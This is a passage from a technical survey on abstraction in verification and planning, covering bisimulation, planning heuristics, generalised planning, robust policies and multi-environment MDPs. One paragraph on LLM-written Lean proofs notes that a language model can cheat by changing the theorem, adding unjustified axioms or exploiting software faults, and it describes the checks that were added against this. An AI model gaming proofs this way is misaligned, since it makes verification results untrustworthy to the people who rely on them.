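An existential abstraction simulates the original model, which means it can match every step the original makes. Any property that holds on all runs of the abstract model therefore holds on all runs of the original. This does not work for EF dock (some run reaches the dock), because the abstract model may contain a route to the dock that the original lacks. "Eventually" properties carry over if they hold in the abstract model, but merging states often makes them fail there. For example, if all cells away from the charger form one abstract state, that state has a step to itself, and the checker reports that the robot may never return.

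A bisimulation requires the match to work in both directions. Two states can be merged only if the same basic facts hold in both and both can step into exactly the same merged states. This preserves the truth of every LTL and CTL formula, so there are no spurious counterexamples. If 17 of the 20 doors on the patrol robot's floor are out of its reach, states that differ only in those doors are bisimilar, and merging them reduces 419 million states to 3,200.

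Exact merging can also keep distinctions that a proof doesn't need. On the 100 × 100 floor, if "stranded" is the only relevant fact, all states with b ≥ d are bisimilar, but states with b < d must be separated by how many steps remain before the robot is stranded. The smallest exact model therefore has 199 states, or infinitely many on a floor of unlimited size. The one-sided abstraction needs only two, because it merges all the states with b < d, none of which the robot can reach.

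In a stochastic environment, two states can be merged exactly only if they also have the same total probability of moving into each merged state. A door that opens with probability 0.5 and one that opens with probability 0.6 therefore have to stay separate. One-sided merging is still possible, but it gives a range of probabilities. If the robot gets two tries at one of these doors and the model does not record which, it gets through with a probability between 0.75 and 0.84. This range shows that the probability is at least 0.7 and less than 0.9, but the model must be refined to check whether it is at least 0.8. Game abstraction applies a similar idea to whole families of environments. Counterexamples also become more complicated, because it usually takes many runs together to exceed a probability limit.

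### Estimates that guide a planner

When a checker examines a fixed policy, the extra steps in an abstraction make the system look more dangerous than it is. They make a planner's task look easier, because the planner chooses which steps to take. The best plan in the abstraction is therefore always at least as good as the best real plan.

Planners use this cost as an estimate to guide A* search. A* repeatedly extends the partial plan with the lowest sum of cost so far and estimated remaining cost. If the estimates are admissible, meaning they never exceed the true remaining cost, A* returns a plan with the lowest possible cost.

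*Counterexample-Guided Cartesian Abstraction Refinement for Classical Planning* (Seipp and Helmert, 2018) compares several kinds of abstraction on a task in which a robot must carry a ball from room A to room B. The task has six states, and the optimal plan has three steps: grab, move, drop.

- A pattern database keeps only some of the variables and stores the distance to the goal for every combination of their values. Keeping the ball's position gives an estimate of 2, because the move between rooms disappears. Keeping only the robot's position gives 0.
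- A Cartesian abstraction gives each abstract state a set of possible values for every variable. One example has three abstract states: the robot is in room A with the ball undelivered, the robot is in room B with the ball undelivered, or the ball is in room B and the robot is anywhere. The estimate from the start is 2.
- Merge-and-shrink combines the variables one at a time and merges states along the way to keep the model small. It can represent any abstraction, though not always compactly.

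Cartesian abstractions are easy to refine. A refinement can split a single abstract state in two, whereas adding a variable to a pattern database at least doubles its size. In a merge-and-shrink abstraction, testing whether one abstract state can reach another in one step can take 100 million operations, and refinement may need millions of such tests.

Seipp and Helmert use the refinement loop to build the estimates. Their planner finds a lowest-cost abstract plan, tries it on the real task, and splits an abstract state where the plan fails. Unlike a verifier, the planner can stop at any time, because every intermediate abstraction gives admissible estimates. Later rounds improve the estimates less and less, so the planner builds several small abstractions and adds up their estimates. To keep the sum admissible, it divides each action's cost among the abstractions so that no cost is counted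 twice.

The form of the abstraction limits what it can express. *Abstract Interpretation for Generalized Heuristic Search in Model-Based Planning* (2022) illustrates Cartesian abstraction by replacing a fuel level with an interval, such as 0 to 1,000. Intervals treat each variable separately, so for the battery robot, a Cartesian abstraction would need a separate interval for each distance to express b ≥ d. The paper also takes predicates from the conditions under which actions are possible. For the robot, this would give b ≥ d + 2, which is close to the right predicate but can become false after an outward step.

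Language models can now help choose abstractions. In *LLM-Evolved Pattern Generators for Optimal Classical Planning*, Phung, Drexler and colleagues (2026) had a language model write and repeatedly improve a program that selects the patterns for any task of a given type. They scored each version on up to 129 training tasks. The final programs matched or beat the best existing method in four of seven planning domains. A badly chosen pattern makes the search slower, but the search still finds an optimal plan because the estimates are admissible for every choice of pattern.

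### Proofs that no plan exists

If the goal is unreachable in the abstraction, it is unreachable in the original. *Fast Detection of Unsolvable Planning Instances Using Local Consistency* points out that proving a planning problem unsolvable is the same task as verifying a safety property, because both require proving that no sequence of actions leads to a given state.

Hoffmann, Kissmann and Torralba (2014), in *“Distance”? Who Cares?*, adapted merge-and-shrink to determine only whether a plan exists. The planner can ignore plan length, so it can merge more states. If a robot can move freely between two rooms, whatever the values of the variables not yet combined, the planner can merge the two positions without losing any information about whether a plan exists, even though they are at different distances from the goal.

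The table shows how many unsolvable tasks each method proved unsolvable within 30 minutes and 4 gigabytes of memory. In the fuel tasks, there is too little fuel to make the deliveries. In the narrow-gap tasks, several agents have to pass through a small hole in a wall, and no cell can be used twice.

| Method | All 183 | Fuel (25) | Sliding tiles (20) | Narrow gap (25) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search without estimates | 66 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
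| Decision diagrams | 73 | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| hᵐᵃˣ, a standard estimate | 78 | 0 | 10 | 21 |
| Merge-and-shrink, exact merging | 101 | 25 | 0 | 5 |
| Merge-and-shrink, ignoring distance | 111 | 25 | 10 | 5 |

Abstraction works very well on the fuel tasks but poorly on the narrow gap, where every visited cell restricts all later movement. The extra merging increased the total, but all of the increase came from the sliding-tile puzzles.

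Anyone can check a plan by simulating it, but a planner's finding that no plan exists used to be harder to check. In *Unsolvability Certificates for Classical Planning*, Eriksson, Röger and Helmert developed certificates for such findings that a separate program can verify efficiently. The certificates cover searches that use pattern databases or a common form of merge-and-shrink.

### Checking the parts separately

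Abstraction can also replace a whole component with an assumption about its behaviour. Suppose the robot's model has 3,200 states and it shares a building with a lift whose software has 50,000. The combined system can have 160 million states. To show that the robot never drives into the empty lift shaft, a checker only needs to assume that the lift's doors never open unless the cabin is there.

Assume-guarantee reasoning splits the proof into two checks. The first shows that the robot is safe with any lift that satisfies the assumption. If a two-state model can represent the assumption, this check covers at most 6,400 states. The second discharges the assumption by showing that the actual lift satisfies it, whichever buttons anyone presses, and covers 50,000 states. Without the second check, the safety result might not apply to the actual lift.

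Sometimes each component's guarantee relies on the other's. This reasoning is sound for suitable "never" properties if each component keeps its guarantee as long as the other has kept its own so far, because neither can then be the first to fail. For "eventually" properties, the argument can be circular. For example, if the robot calls the lift only after the doors have opened, and the doors open only after a call, each would act if the other did, but the robot never calls and the doors never open.

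*Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (2013) makes a similar split within one agent. It checks the agent's choices and assumes that a separate analysis has established what the control system does in response. The check can show that the agent never chooses an option it believes is unsafe, but not that its beliefs are correct.

In *Automated verification of resource requirements in multi-agent systems using abstraction*, Alechina, Logan and colleagues at the University of Nottingham apply decomposition to groups of agents that solve problems by reasoning from rules and exchanging messages. They check whether a group reaches the right answer, and how much time and how many messages it needs. They model some agents in full and replace others with temporal-logic formulas about their outward behaviour. For example, a formula could state that a map service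 answers every request within three steps, without describing how the service finds the answer.

*Verifying Requirements for Resource-Bounded Agents* (Rakib, 2011) addresses state explosion by reducing the number of possible steps from each state. Rakib first tried standard model checkers on two typical reasoning problems. Both the experiments and a complexity analysis suggested that problems of a reasonable size would be intractable without this reduction. Rakib then built a tool that replaces agents with formulas and models the order in which an agent applies its rules, instead of allowing every order. The tool was tested on case studies that included route planning and a health alarm system for the home.

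### Contracts proposed by language models

Decomposition requires written assumptions, which most software lacks. In *Agentic Model Checking* (2026), Sun, Liu and colleagues have language models propose a contract for each function, consisting of a precondition that the caller must satisfy and a postcondition that the function guarantees in return. A bounded model checker then checks the function against its contract, and can use the contract in place of the function's code when checking its callers.

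The battery robot's "drive home" routine could go through the same process. A language model might first propose the precondition "the battery is not empty". The checker finds a counterexample in which the robot is two cells from home with one unit of charge left. The model then proposes that the charge must cover the distance home (b ≥ d), and the checker confirms that the robot gets home under this condition. Finally, the checker tests whether b ≥ d holds whenever the patrol routine calls "drive home". In the paper's example, a function reads four bytes from memory. The first proposed precondition is that the address is not null, and the refined one is that four readable bytes start at that address.

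Making a precondition stricter can hide real faults, because a strict enough precondition excludes any counterexample. Sun and colleagues therefore accept a stricter precondition only if a solver finds no observed caller that violates it. In a test on 600 functions of an operating system written largely by AI, 95 proposed revisions failed the checks. This safeguard cannot cover callers outside the program, and the proofs hold only for runs up to a chosen length.

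Their tool, BMC-Agent, reported 43 possible faults in those 600 functions, and the researchers confirmed 21 of them. The run cost an estimated $90, or 15 cents per function. By 23 November 2026, Linux maintainers had accepted 14 fixes for faults the tool found.

The next table compares it with CBMC, the bounded model checker it uses, and with CPAchecker, which relies on predicate abstraction and CEGAR. The library tasks come from an Amazon utility library, and every driver task contains an error that the tool should reach.

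| Tool | Correct library tasks proved (20) | Faulty library tasks found (7) | Linux driver errors found (29) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BMC-Agent with CBMC | 18 | 7 | 18 |
| CBMC alone | 18 | 7 | 10 |
| CPAchecker | 5 | 4 | 13 |

On the library tasks, BMC-Agent included all the relevant code in each query, so it did essentially the same work as CBMC. It had an advantage on the drivers, where there was too much code to check at once.

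### Is finding the predicate as hard as the proof?

Given the predicate b ≥ d, the rest of the battery proof takes four lines. One could therefore object that abstraction only moves the difficulty to finding the right predicate.

The objection is correct in the worst case. No method can find a sufficient predicate for every correct robot on floors of every size, because that would solve the halting problem. For finite systems with compact descriptions, no method can always find and check a suitable predicate in polynomial time unless P = PSPACE. Rümmer compares the search to finding the right induction hypothesis in mathematics, where a true statement is often too weak to prove by induction on its own. In a program that computes Fibonacci numbers, for example, the current number a is never negative, but proving this by induction also requires b ≥ 0, where b is the next number. The difficulty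 also arises in practice, as CPAchecker reached no verdict on 17 of the 27 library tasks.

But if a guessed predicate is wrong, the check fails and the tool loses only time, so the guesses can come from an unreliable source. When Sun and colleagues asked a language model to annotate 251 small C programs, a separate verifier accepted a complete set of annotations for 209 of them within five attempts. An older system using the same language model succeeded on 219. Guessing is therefore often, but not always, enough for programs of this size.

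The check gives no such protection against a false assumption about the physical world. The battery proof assumes that each step uses at most one unit. If an ageing battery drains faster, b ≥ d still passes every check, but the robot can be stranded.

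## Plans that work for every instance

The predicate b ≥ d proves a given robot correct on open floors of every size, but someone has to write the robot's rule first. Generalised planning searches for such a rule, a single program or controller that solves every instance of a planning domain. The domain fixes the actions and the types of object, and an instance adds particular objects, a starting state and a goal. If the general plan is correct, a new instance needs no further search or checking.

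### Plans with loops

A plan for an unknown number of objects needs a loop, such as "while any cupboard is unlocked, lock the next one". Much of the early work on such plans relied heavily on theorem provers, because proving a loop correct usually requires induction. *Planning with Loops* (Levesque, 2005) separated finding a plan from proving it correct. Its planner looks for a program that works for a small number of objects, then tests it on a larger number. For example, if a robot has to fell a tree that takes an unknown number of axe strokes, the planner might find a loop that works for up to three strokes and test it on up to a hundred.

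A plan can pass such a test and still fail for larger numbers, just as the robot first fails on a floor 1,025 cells wide. Levesque left the proof that a plan works for every number to a separate step, and only sketched a theory of it.

### One plan for several environments

*Generalized Planning* (Hu and De Giacomo, 2011) defines the problem without reference to any planning language. The agent has a list of actions and a list of possible observations, and a plan maps each history of observations to an action or to "stop". The plan has to reach the goal in each of a set of deterministic environments, which may have nothing in common except the agent.

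If the set of environments is finite, ordinary planning is enough. The planner runs a copy of the agent in every environment at once and chooses an action for each copy. Copies that have made the same observations so far must receive the same action.

In one version of the 2 × 2 floor, the doors are fixed, at least one is open, and the robot senses only its own cell. The doors have three possible settings, so there are three copies. All three go east and push south. Two reach the dock, and the third is still in the north-east cell. Its observations now differ from the others', so the planner can send it west, south and east. Together, the three lists of actions form the retrying controller's plan.

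This problem is PSPACE-complete if the input lists each environment's states, and EXPSPACE-complete if it describes the environments compactly. Planning with deterministic actions and partial observability has the same complexity, as expected if we treat the unknown environment as a hidden variable that never changes.

For infinite sets, Hu and De Giacomo studied one-dimensional problems, in which the agent processes an unknown number of objects one at a time. A state consists of the number of objects left and m yes-or-no facts. Each action either lowers the number by one or leaves it unchanged. The agent can tell only whether the number is zero, and the number doesn't affect what the actions do unless it is zero.

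A plan that works for any number of objects then exists exactly when there is a plan that works for 0 to 2ᵐ objects. Suppose a gripper has to remove all the blocks that stand on block x. The only other fact is whether the gripper is holding a block, so m = 1 and a plan for up to two blocks is enough. One such plan is to pick up the top block, stop if x is clear, and otherwise put the block aside and pick up the second one. The gripper is empty before each pick, so the facts are the same both times. The plan can therefore return to its beginning when it reaches the second pick, and this loop clears any number of blocks. With more facts, some combination of them must still recur within 2ᵐ objects.

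A related theorem shows when tests like Levesque's are enough to prove a plan correct. If a plan with l memory states works for every number of objects from 0 to l · 2ᵐ + 1, it works for any number. The loop above needs two memory states, so testing it on towers with up to five blocks above x proves it correct for all towers. This bound is a cutoff like the ones for robot swarms, but it applies to the number of objects instead of robots.

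### Clearing a block in a tower of any height

One-dimensional problems rule out any action that raises the number, such as putting a block back on the tower, but qualitative numeric problems allow such actions. Bonet and Geffner (2019), in *Qualitative Numerical Planning*, use the same task as an example. It comes from Blocksworld, a standard test domain in which a gripper moves blocks between towers on a table. Ten numbered blocks can stand in 58,941,091 arrangements, not counting the states in which the gripper holds a block.

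The abstract model keeps only two features of the arrangement: whether the gripper is holding a block and the number n of blocks above x. It has four actions.

| Action | Possible when | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Pick above x | gripper empty, n > 0 | gripper full, n falls |
| Put aside | gripper full | gripper empty |
| Put above x | gripper full | gripper empty, n rises |
| Pick another block | gripper empty | gripper full |

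The model does not specify how far n rises or falls, and a policy may use only the fact that n is zero or not. This leaves four abstract states for towers of every height. After a rise, n is certainly above zero. After a fall, n may be zero or not, because the model does not record whether the block was the last one. The result is a small planning problem with nondeterministic actions and full observability, and two rules solve it:

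- If the gripper is empty and n > 0, pick above x.
- If the gripper is full and n > 0, put the block aside.

This is a strong cyclic plan, because n = 0 always remains reachable.

### Why fairness is not enough

If the second rule is changed to "put the block above x", the policy is still strong cyclic in the small abstract problem, because any pick may be the last, and on every fair run one of them is. But in a real tower with two blocks above x, the gripper takes the top block off, puts it back, and repeats forever. With only one block above x, the first pick clears x and the policy succeeds, so a test on the smallest tower would not reveal the fault.

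n reaches zero only if the gripper removes more blocks than it puts back, not by chance. It is therefore safe to assume only that n will reach zero if it keeps falling and, from some point on, never rises. Bonet and Geffner (2018), in *Features, Projections, and Representation Change for Generalized Planning*, call such outcomes "conditionally fair".

A policy therefore has to pass two tests. It must be strong cyclic, and it must terminate under this weaker assumption. Siddharth Srivastava and colleagues introduced a termination test called Sieve in 2011. It works on the graph of abstract states that the policy can reach:

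1. Find the groups of states in which every state can reach every other. Every loop lies inside one of these groups.
2. Look for a group and a variable such that some step in the group lowers the variable and no step in the group raises it. No run can take the lowering steps forever, so delete them.
3. Repeat until no loops remain, in which case the policy terminates, or until loops remain but no variable qualifies, in which case it does not.

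The original policy has one loop, "pick above x, put aside", which lowers n and never raises it. Sieve therefore deletes the picking step, and no loop remains. The loop "pick above x, put above x" both lowers and raises n, so Sieve cannot break it.

Sieve needs more than one round to handle nested loops. Suppose the gripper works through a row of towers, where X is the number of towers not yet started and Y is the number of blocks left on the current one. Moving to the next tower lowers X but raises Y. In the first round, Sieve can delete only the steps that lower X, because no step raises X. Those were also the only steps that raised Y, so in the second round Sieve can delete the steps that lower Y.

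Sieve takes time polynomial in the number of abstract states, which can be exponential in the number of features. It can also reject policies that terminate. A gripper that repeatedly removes two blocks and puts one back lowers n by one in each round and clears any tower, but Sieve rejects this policy because n rises somewhere in the loop. *Hierarchical Decomposition and Analysis for Generalized Planning* (2022) explains that Sieve is exact when the sizes of changes are unknown, but can fail to recognize policies that terminate only because the sizes are fixed.

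Planning with exact amounts is undecidable, for much the same reason that verifying a robot on grids of every size is undecidable. Qualitative variables leave out exact amounts, so they cannot be used as counters. This makes the planning problem decidable, and finding a policy is EXP-complete.

A planner that generated strong cyclic policies one by one and ran Sieve on each might have to try a doubly exponential number. Bonet and Geffner's 2019 paper therefore builds termination into the planning problem. The plan must place a variable on a stack before lowering it, and cannot raise it while it is there. Counters limit how often the plan can put variables on the stack and take them off. An ordinary planner solved the resulting version of the block problem in 0.08 seconds. An earlier translation, which Bonet and Geffner published with two colleagues in 2017, wrongly accepted a policy that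 loops forever.

### From the abstract problem to real instances

The two rules refer to "a block above x", not to any particular block. Bonet and Geffner proved in 2018 that a solution of the abstract problem solves every concrete instance if three conditions hold:

- The starting state of every instance fits the abstract starting condition.
- Every reachable state that fits the abstract goal satisfies the real goal.
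- Whenever an abstract action is possible in a reachable state, at least one real action changes the features in the way the abstract action describes.

When a checker verifies a fixed policy, the abstract model must be able to match every real step. Here the planner chooses the actions, so every abstract action must have a real action that carries it out.

"Pick another block" fails the last condition because there is no other block to pick when all the blocks are in a single tower. The policy is still correct because it never uses this action. "Put aside" meets the condition only because the table in Blocksworld always has room. If space were limited, the same two rules could leave the gripper holding a block with nowhere to put it.

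The method also gives the patrol robot a general route to its dock. The features are the robot's east–west and north–south distances from the dock, and each abstract action lowers one of them. Bonet and Geffner (2018) used a planner that took 54 milliseconds to find a policy for grids of any size. Under this policy, the robot reduces one distance to zero, then the other. An inner wall makes the abstraction unsound, since a robot directly behind the wall may have no move that brings it closer to the dock.

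The length of the shortest remaining plan is a feature that works in every domain, including those with walls. An agent that always takes a step that lowers this length will solve every solvable instance. But computing it means solving the planning problem, so a general plan only saves work if its features are quick to compute.

The abstraction must also be shown to be sound for infinitely many instances. *Automatic Verification of Sound Abstractions for Generalized Planning* (2022) turns the conditions for soundness into formulas for a theorem prover, again using the clearing of a block as an example. *A Syntactic Approach to Computing Complete and Sound Abstraction* (2024) points out that an abstraction learned from a few instances may be unsound for the rest. *An Automatic Sound and Complete Abstraction Method for Generalized Planning* (2025) presents a method that guarantees soundness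 from the start, but only for domains in which it can count interchangeable objects instead of naming them.

### Learned policies

In *Learning General Policies From Examples*, Bonet and Geffner (2025) learn both the features and the rules. A planner first solves some training instances. An algorithm then selects features that distinguish the good steps in these plans from bad ones. Earlier methods of this kind could handle at most hundreds of states and features, because they encoded every state of every training instance in one large logical formula. The new method handles millions of states and hundreds of thousands of features.

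A policy solves an instance if it never runs out of instructions before the goal, never enters a dead end and never loops. The learning method selects features so that the rules cannot loop. This guarantee follows from the rules alone, so it covers every instance, including ones far larger than those in training. The other two properties depend on an instance's states, and the method can check them only on the instances it has. A person still has to analyse a learned policy to show that it is correct everywhere. This is possible with a few readable rules, but the policies that neural networks learn are opaque.

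*Learning to Search and Searching to Learn for Generalization in Planning* (2026) describes learned policies that are "nearly perfect" and need no search. Such policies are useful for an agent that can tolerate an occasional failure, but they are not a solution for every instance. A compact general policy may be hard or impossible to learn for some domains, such as Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes through a warehouse. In Sokoban, the learned knowledge only guides a search.

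### Programs written by language models

Language models can write general plans as ordinary computer programs. *GenePlan* (Murray, Dervovic and colleagues, 2026) had a language model write Python planners and improve them over many generations, keeping those that produced short plans. Across eight domains, the programs averaged 0.91 on a scale that rewards short plans, compared with 0.93 for the best conventional planners. The programs took half a second per task and cost $1.82 per domain to develop. The evidence comes from test tasks, so it does not establish that any of the programs solves every task in its domain.

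A program can also estimate how promising each state is and leave a search to choose the actions. A wrong estimate can slow the search but cannot make it accept an invalid plan. *Language Models For Generalised PDDL Planning* (2025) studies both uses of programs, on domains written in PDDL, the standard language for describing them.

In *Improved Generalized Planning with LLMs through Strategy Refinement and Reflection* (2025), a language model describes a strategy in words and then turns it into a Python program. The programs solved every test task in 14 domains. Katharina Stein and colleagues then analysed programs by hand and proved that they solve all instances.

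In *Provably Complete Generalized Planning with LLMs*, Stein, Jain and colleagues (2026) automated the proofs. A converter translates the domain into the proof language Lean. A language model, GPT-5.6-Sol, then writes the general plan as a program, along with a proof that, for every starting state and goal that satisfy the user's constraints, each action in the program's plan is possible when its turn comes and the last action leaves the goal satisfied. Lean then checks the proof.

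In one domain, a man walks along a one-way path from a shed to a gate and has to tighten all the nuts at the gate. Spanners lie along the path, and each can tighten only one nut. The general plan is to pick up every spanner on the way and use a different one for each nut. A plan that left too many spanners behind would reach a dead end, because the man cannot go back. The constraints require, among other things, that there are at least as many spanners as nuts and that the path contains no cycle.

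The model produced working programs for all 13 domains in the study, and Lean accepted proofs for 12. For seven domains, the model wrote the whole proof at once and needed two to four versions. For the other six, its output stated that a complete proof in one go would be too complex. It then wrote a sketch with unproved lemmas and repaired the pieces one by one, which worked for five of them. Program and proof together took 9 to 54 minutes per domain. Earlier automatic proofs had covered only simple cases, such as clearing one block or delivering packages with a single vehicle.

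The exception was Transport, a delivery domain. The program for it solved every task in the easy and medium test sets, but its correctness on all instances remains unproved. Stein and colleagues had proved their earlier Python program for this domain correct by hand, which suggests that the model failed because the proof was too hard for it, not because the strategy is wrong. In Rovers, the model found a proof even though there was none by hand.

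The experiment provides less evidence about whether a model can discover general plans, because Stein and colleagues supplied strategies from the earlier study and corrected them where necessary. They also had to guard against cheating, since a language model can make a proof pass by changing the theorem, adding an unjustified axiom or exploiting a fault in the software. The system therefore confirms that the theorem has the exact required wording, inspects the axioms, and rechecks the finished proof from scratch.

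These checks do not cover the constraints, which people wrote for each domain along with facts that stay true throughout every run. If the constraints contradict each other, no instance satisfies them and the theorem is true of any program. If they are too narrow, the proof leaves out instances the user cares about. For the patrol robot, the constraints would have to state which floor plans are possible and that at least one open route leads to the dock.

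## Checking a finite family of environments at once

If nobody can prove a general plan correct, the claim can be limited to a finite family of floors, but that family may still be far too large to check one floor at a time. Suppose the patrol robot works on a 10 × 10 floor and any cell may be blocked. The robot has at most 100 positions, so each floor plan is easy to check, but there are 2¹⁰⁰ plans, or about 1.3 · 10³⁰. A computer that checked a billion plans per second would need about 40 trillion years. Even if exactly five cells are blocked, there are about 75 million plans.

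### One policy for each environment, or one for all

Checking a family can mean checking whether each environment has some policy that meets the specification, or whether a single policy meets it in all of them. On the 2 × 2 floor with fixed doors, each setting with an open door has a suitable policy, but no rule with one action per cell works in all of these settings.

*Policies Grow on Trees* (Andriushchenko, Češka et al., 2024) defines a policy map, which gives each environment a policy that reaches the goal with at least a required probability, or records that none exists. A policy map is enough if the agent knows its environment before it acts, as in the paper's example of a robot that brings coffee to a desk and scans the room for a chair as it enters. Otherwise, the agent needs a robust policy, a single policy that works in every environment in the family.

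Computing a policy map one environment at a time takes time polynomial in the size of each environment and proportional to the number of environments. Deciding whether one memoryless policy works for all of them is NP-complete, even if the input lists the environments one by one.

### Merging the family into a quotient

Solving two floor plans separately repeats nearly all the work if they differ in only one cell. Andriushchenko and colleagues avoid this by merging the family into one model, the quotient. It has the same states as the individual environments, but includes a separate variant of each action for every different effect the action has across the family.

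On the 10 × 10 floor, 360 moves lead from one cell to a neighbouring one. Each has two variants, because the robot moves if the target cell is free and stays put if it is blocked. These 720 variants describe the moves on all 2¹⁰⁰ floor plans.

A planner that solves the quotient chooses both the action and the variant at each step. Like other abstractions, the quotient makes the planner's task look easier than it is. If even the planner's best result is below the required probability, no environment in the family has a suitable policy. If the result is high enough, the check is inconclusive, because the planner may have treated a cell as free in one step and blocked in another.

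### An opponent who picks the environment

To find a policy that works in every environment, Andriushchenko and colleagues turn the quotient into a game. In each step, the agent chooses an action, and an opponent then chooses the environment in which the action takes effect. If a policy reaches the goal with the required probability against every opponent, it is robust, because for each environment there is an opponent that picks it at every step.

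In their smallest example, the family has two members. The best probability of reaching the goal is 0.8 in the quotient and 0.6 in the game, and what follows depends on the required probability:

- If it is 0.9, neither environment has a suitable policy, because even the quotient reaches only 0.8.
- If it is 0.5, the quotient settles nothing, but the game shows that one policy achieves at least 0.6 in both environments.
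- If it is 0.7, neither result is conclusive.

### Splitting the family

When neither result is conclusive, the method splits the family in two and repeats both tests on each part. It always finishes, because the tests are conclusive for a single environment.

The 2 × 2 floor has four door settings, and this time the robot knows which one it faces. With all four in the family, the opponent can always shut the door the robot is about to use, so the game gives 0. The quotient gives 1 because the planner can choose an open door there. The method therefore splits the family by the upper door. For the two settings in which it is open, the game gives 1 with the policy "east, then south". The method then splits the other two settings by the lower door. If that door is open, "south, then east" works, and if it is shut, the quotient gives 0 and no policy exists.

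The result is a policy tree with three leaves and two policies. Adding twenty doors that don't affect the route would increase the family from four environments to 4,194,304, but the tree could stay the same.

The method decides where to split by looking for a contradiction in the opponent's choices. If the opponent used environment i in one state and environment j in another, the method puts i and j into different parts. Afterwards, it merges policies that agree wherever both apply. For a family of rover planning problems, this reduced about 38,000 policies to 69.

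In 24 minutes, the method found 246 policies that together cover every member of a family of 94 million environments. Solving the environments one by one covered 3.7% of them in 24 hours. The table shows other results. Its first two speed-ups are estimates, because solving those families one by one exceeded the two-hour limit.

| Family | Environments | With a suitable policy | Policies found | Time | Speed-up over one by one |
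|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacles | 400 million | 100% | 2,672 | 4.6 minutes | 1,166 |
| Rover | 20 million | 47% | 69 | 12 minutes | 52 |
| Virus | 70,000 | 83% | 515 | 7 minutes | 0.7 |
| Coffee for four desks | 7,000 | 100% | 2,238 | 1.8 minutes | 0.2 |

Andriushchenko and colleagues also tried putting each whole family into one large model stored as decision diagrams. This was about ten times faster than their own method on two of the 15 families, but it ran out of memory on eight.

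*Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis* (2025) applies the same kind of splitting to a family of candidate policies for a single environment.

### What the opponent's extra power costs

A real chair stays where it is, but the opponent in the game can place it after seeing which way the robot goes. The game can therefore reject a family even when a robust policy exists for it. This causes unnecessary splits but never makes the final policy map wrong.

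In the last row of the table, the clearest case, the robot has to bring coffee to four desks in an empty room, and the family covers the possible positions of the desks. A single policy of visiting every cell works in all 7,000 environments. Solving the game cannot produce this policy, because the opponent can move a desk away from the robot as long as the family has at least two members. The method had to split the family almost into single environments, and took five times as long as solving them one by one.

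Weakening the opponent has drawbacks. If the opponent had to choose before the agent, the agent could respond to the choice, but the game might need an extra state for every combination of state and environment. Andriushchenko and colleagues also tried replacing the opponent with random choices. The resulting model was faster to solve, but its policies were much less robust, and three of the 15 families exceeded a one-hour limit.

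Some families need a large policy map no matter which method is used. On the 10 × 10 floor, 48,620 routes lead from the north-west to the south-east corner using only moves east and south. For each route, the family of all 2¹⁰⁰ plans includes one in which every cell off the route is blocked. Where two of these routes split, the robot has to go east in one plan and south in the other, so a policy with one action per cell cannot work for both. A complete policy map therefore needs at least 48,620 policies, and winding routes add many more. A robot with enough memory to map the floor as it moves could instead explore any of these floors until it found the dock.

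### An agent that does not know its environment

A multi-environment MDP is a finite set of MDPs with the same states and actions. The agent sees the current state but not which MDP it is in, and one policy has to work in all of them. *Multiple-Environment Markov Decision Processes* (2014) studied the case of two environments and showed that the best trade-off between them can require randomness and unlimited memory.

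Van der Vegt, Jansen and Junges (2023), in *Robust Almost-Sure Reachability in Multi-Environment MDPs*, proved that deciding whether a policy can succeed with probability 1 in every environment is PSPACE-complete, which makes it easier than the same problem for POMDPs, which is EXP-complete. Once the agent has ruled out an environment, it never has to consider it again. With n environments, the set of those still possible can therefore shrink at most n − 1 times during a run. A search can handle one such set at a time and go at most n levels deep, which keeps its memory polynomial. In an ordinary POMDP, by contrast, the agent can lose information it had.

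The policy can still be too large to write down. In an example from van der Vegt and colleagues, 2n environments form n pairs. The agent first learns which environment to rule out in each pair, leaving n candidates. It then has n guesses at which environment it is in, and one correct guess reaches the goal. That is just enough to try every candidate if the agent remembers all n results, which takes 2ⁿ memory states. For 20 environments, the policy needs 1,024 memory states, and for 200 it needs about 10³⁰.

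According to *The Value Problem for Multiple-Environment MDPs with Parity Objective* (2025), deciding whether an agent can get as close to certainty as desired is still PSPACE-complete. This takes polynomial time for any fixed number of environments. An algorithm can also approximate the best achievable probability, but it may need doubly exponential memory. No algorithm can solve either problem for POMDPs in general.

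All these results assume that the input lists the environments one by one, which is impossible for a family of 2¹⁰⁰ floor plans.

### Why it can help to toss a coin

An agent can gain a lot by choosing its actions at random when there are several possible environments, though it gains nothing by doing so in a single known one. Suppose exactly one of the two doors on the 2 × 2 floor is open, and the robot's battery lasts only two moves. Any fixed choice fails in one of the two environments, but a robot that tosses a coin docks with probability 0.5 in both.

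Brice and colleagues give an example with four actions and two possible starting states. Action a is best from one start and action b from the other, and choosing between them at random guarantees a success probability of 0.5. Neither c nor d is the best choice from either start, but choosing between them at random guarantees 0.75. For instance, suppose one action succeeds with probability 0.9 in the first environment and 0.6 in the second, and another does the reverse. Either action alone guarantees only 0.6, but choosing between them with a fair coin gives 0.75 in both environments.

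The guarantee holds on average over the coin tosses. Randomising does not help with a requirement such as "the robot never reaches the stairs in any environment", since it only adds runs that might violate the requirement.

Allowing random choices gives infinitely many ways to mix policies, but Brice and colleagues proved that, if the number of steps is limited, mixing at most n deterministic policies is enough for n environments. Each deterministic policy has n scores, one per environment, which make it a point in n-dimensional space. Mixing policies produces the points between them, and a theorem of geometry shows that n of the original points are enough to match any guarantee. A search can therefore guess n policies, working through each one action at a time and keeping only the scores of the parts it has finished. This takes polynomial memory, and the problem is PSPACE-complete, as it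 is for a single POMDP.

In practice, the number of steps is the main obstacle. A faster algorithm by the same group, which can use exponential memory, took 13 minutes to solve a problem with 574 states and 35 environments for five steps. Bovy and colleagues' earlier tool did not finish it within an hour. The new algorithm could handle runs of at most seven steps.

### When several environments are harder than one

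*On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs* (Bovy, Probine and colleagues, 2026) shows that adding environments changes the complexity class of some simpler problems. The table covers problems with a limited number of steps, where the input lists each environment state by state.

| Agent and environment | One environment | Several environments |
|---|---|---|
| The agent sees the whole state | P | PSPACE-complete |
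| The agent sees nothing | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Everything is deterministic, and the agent sees part of the state | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| General case | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |

Choosing at random between several blind problems gives one larger blind problem, and the same holds for deterministic problems, so the methods for a single environment still apply. But choosing at random between several fully observable environments gives a partially observable problem, because the agent cannot see which environment it is in.

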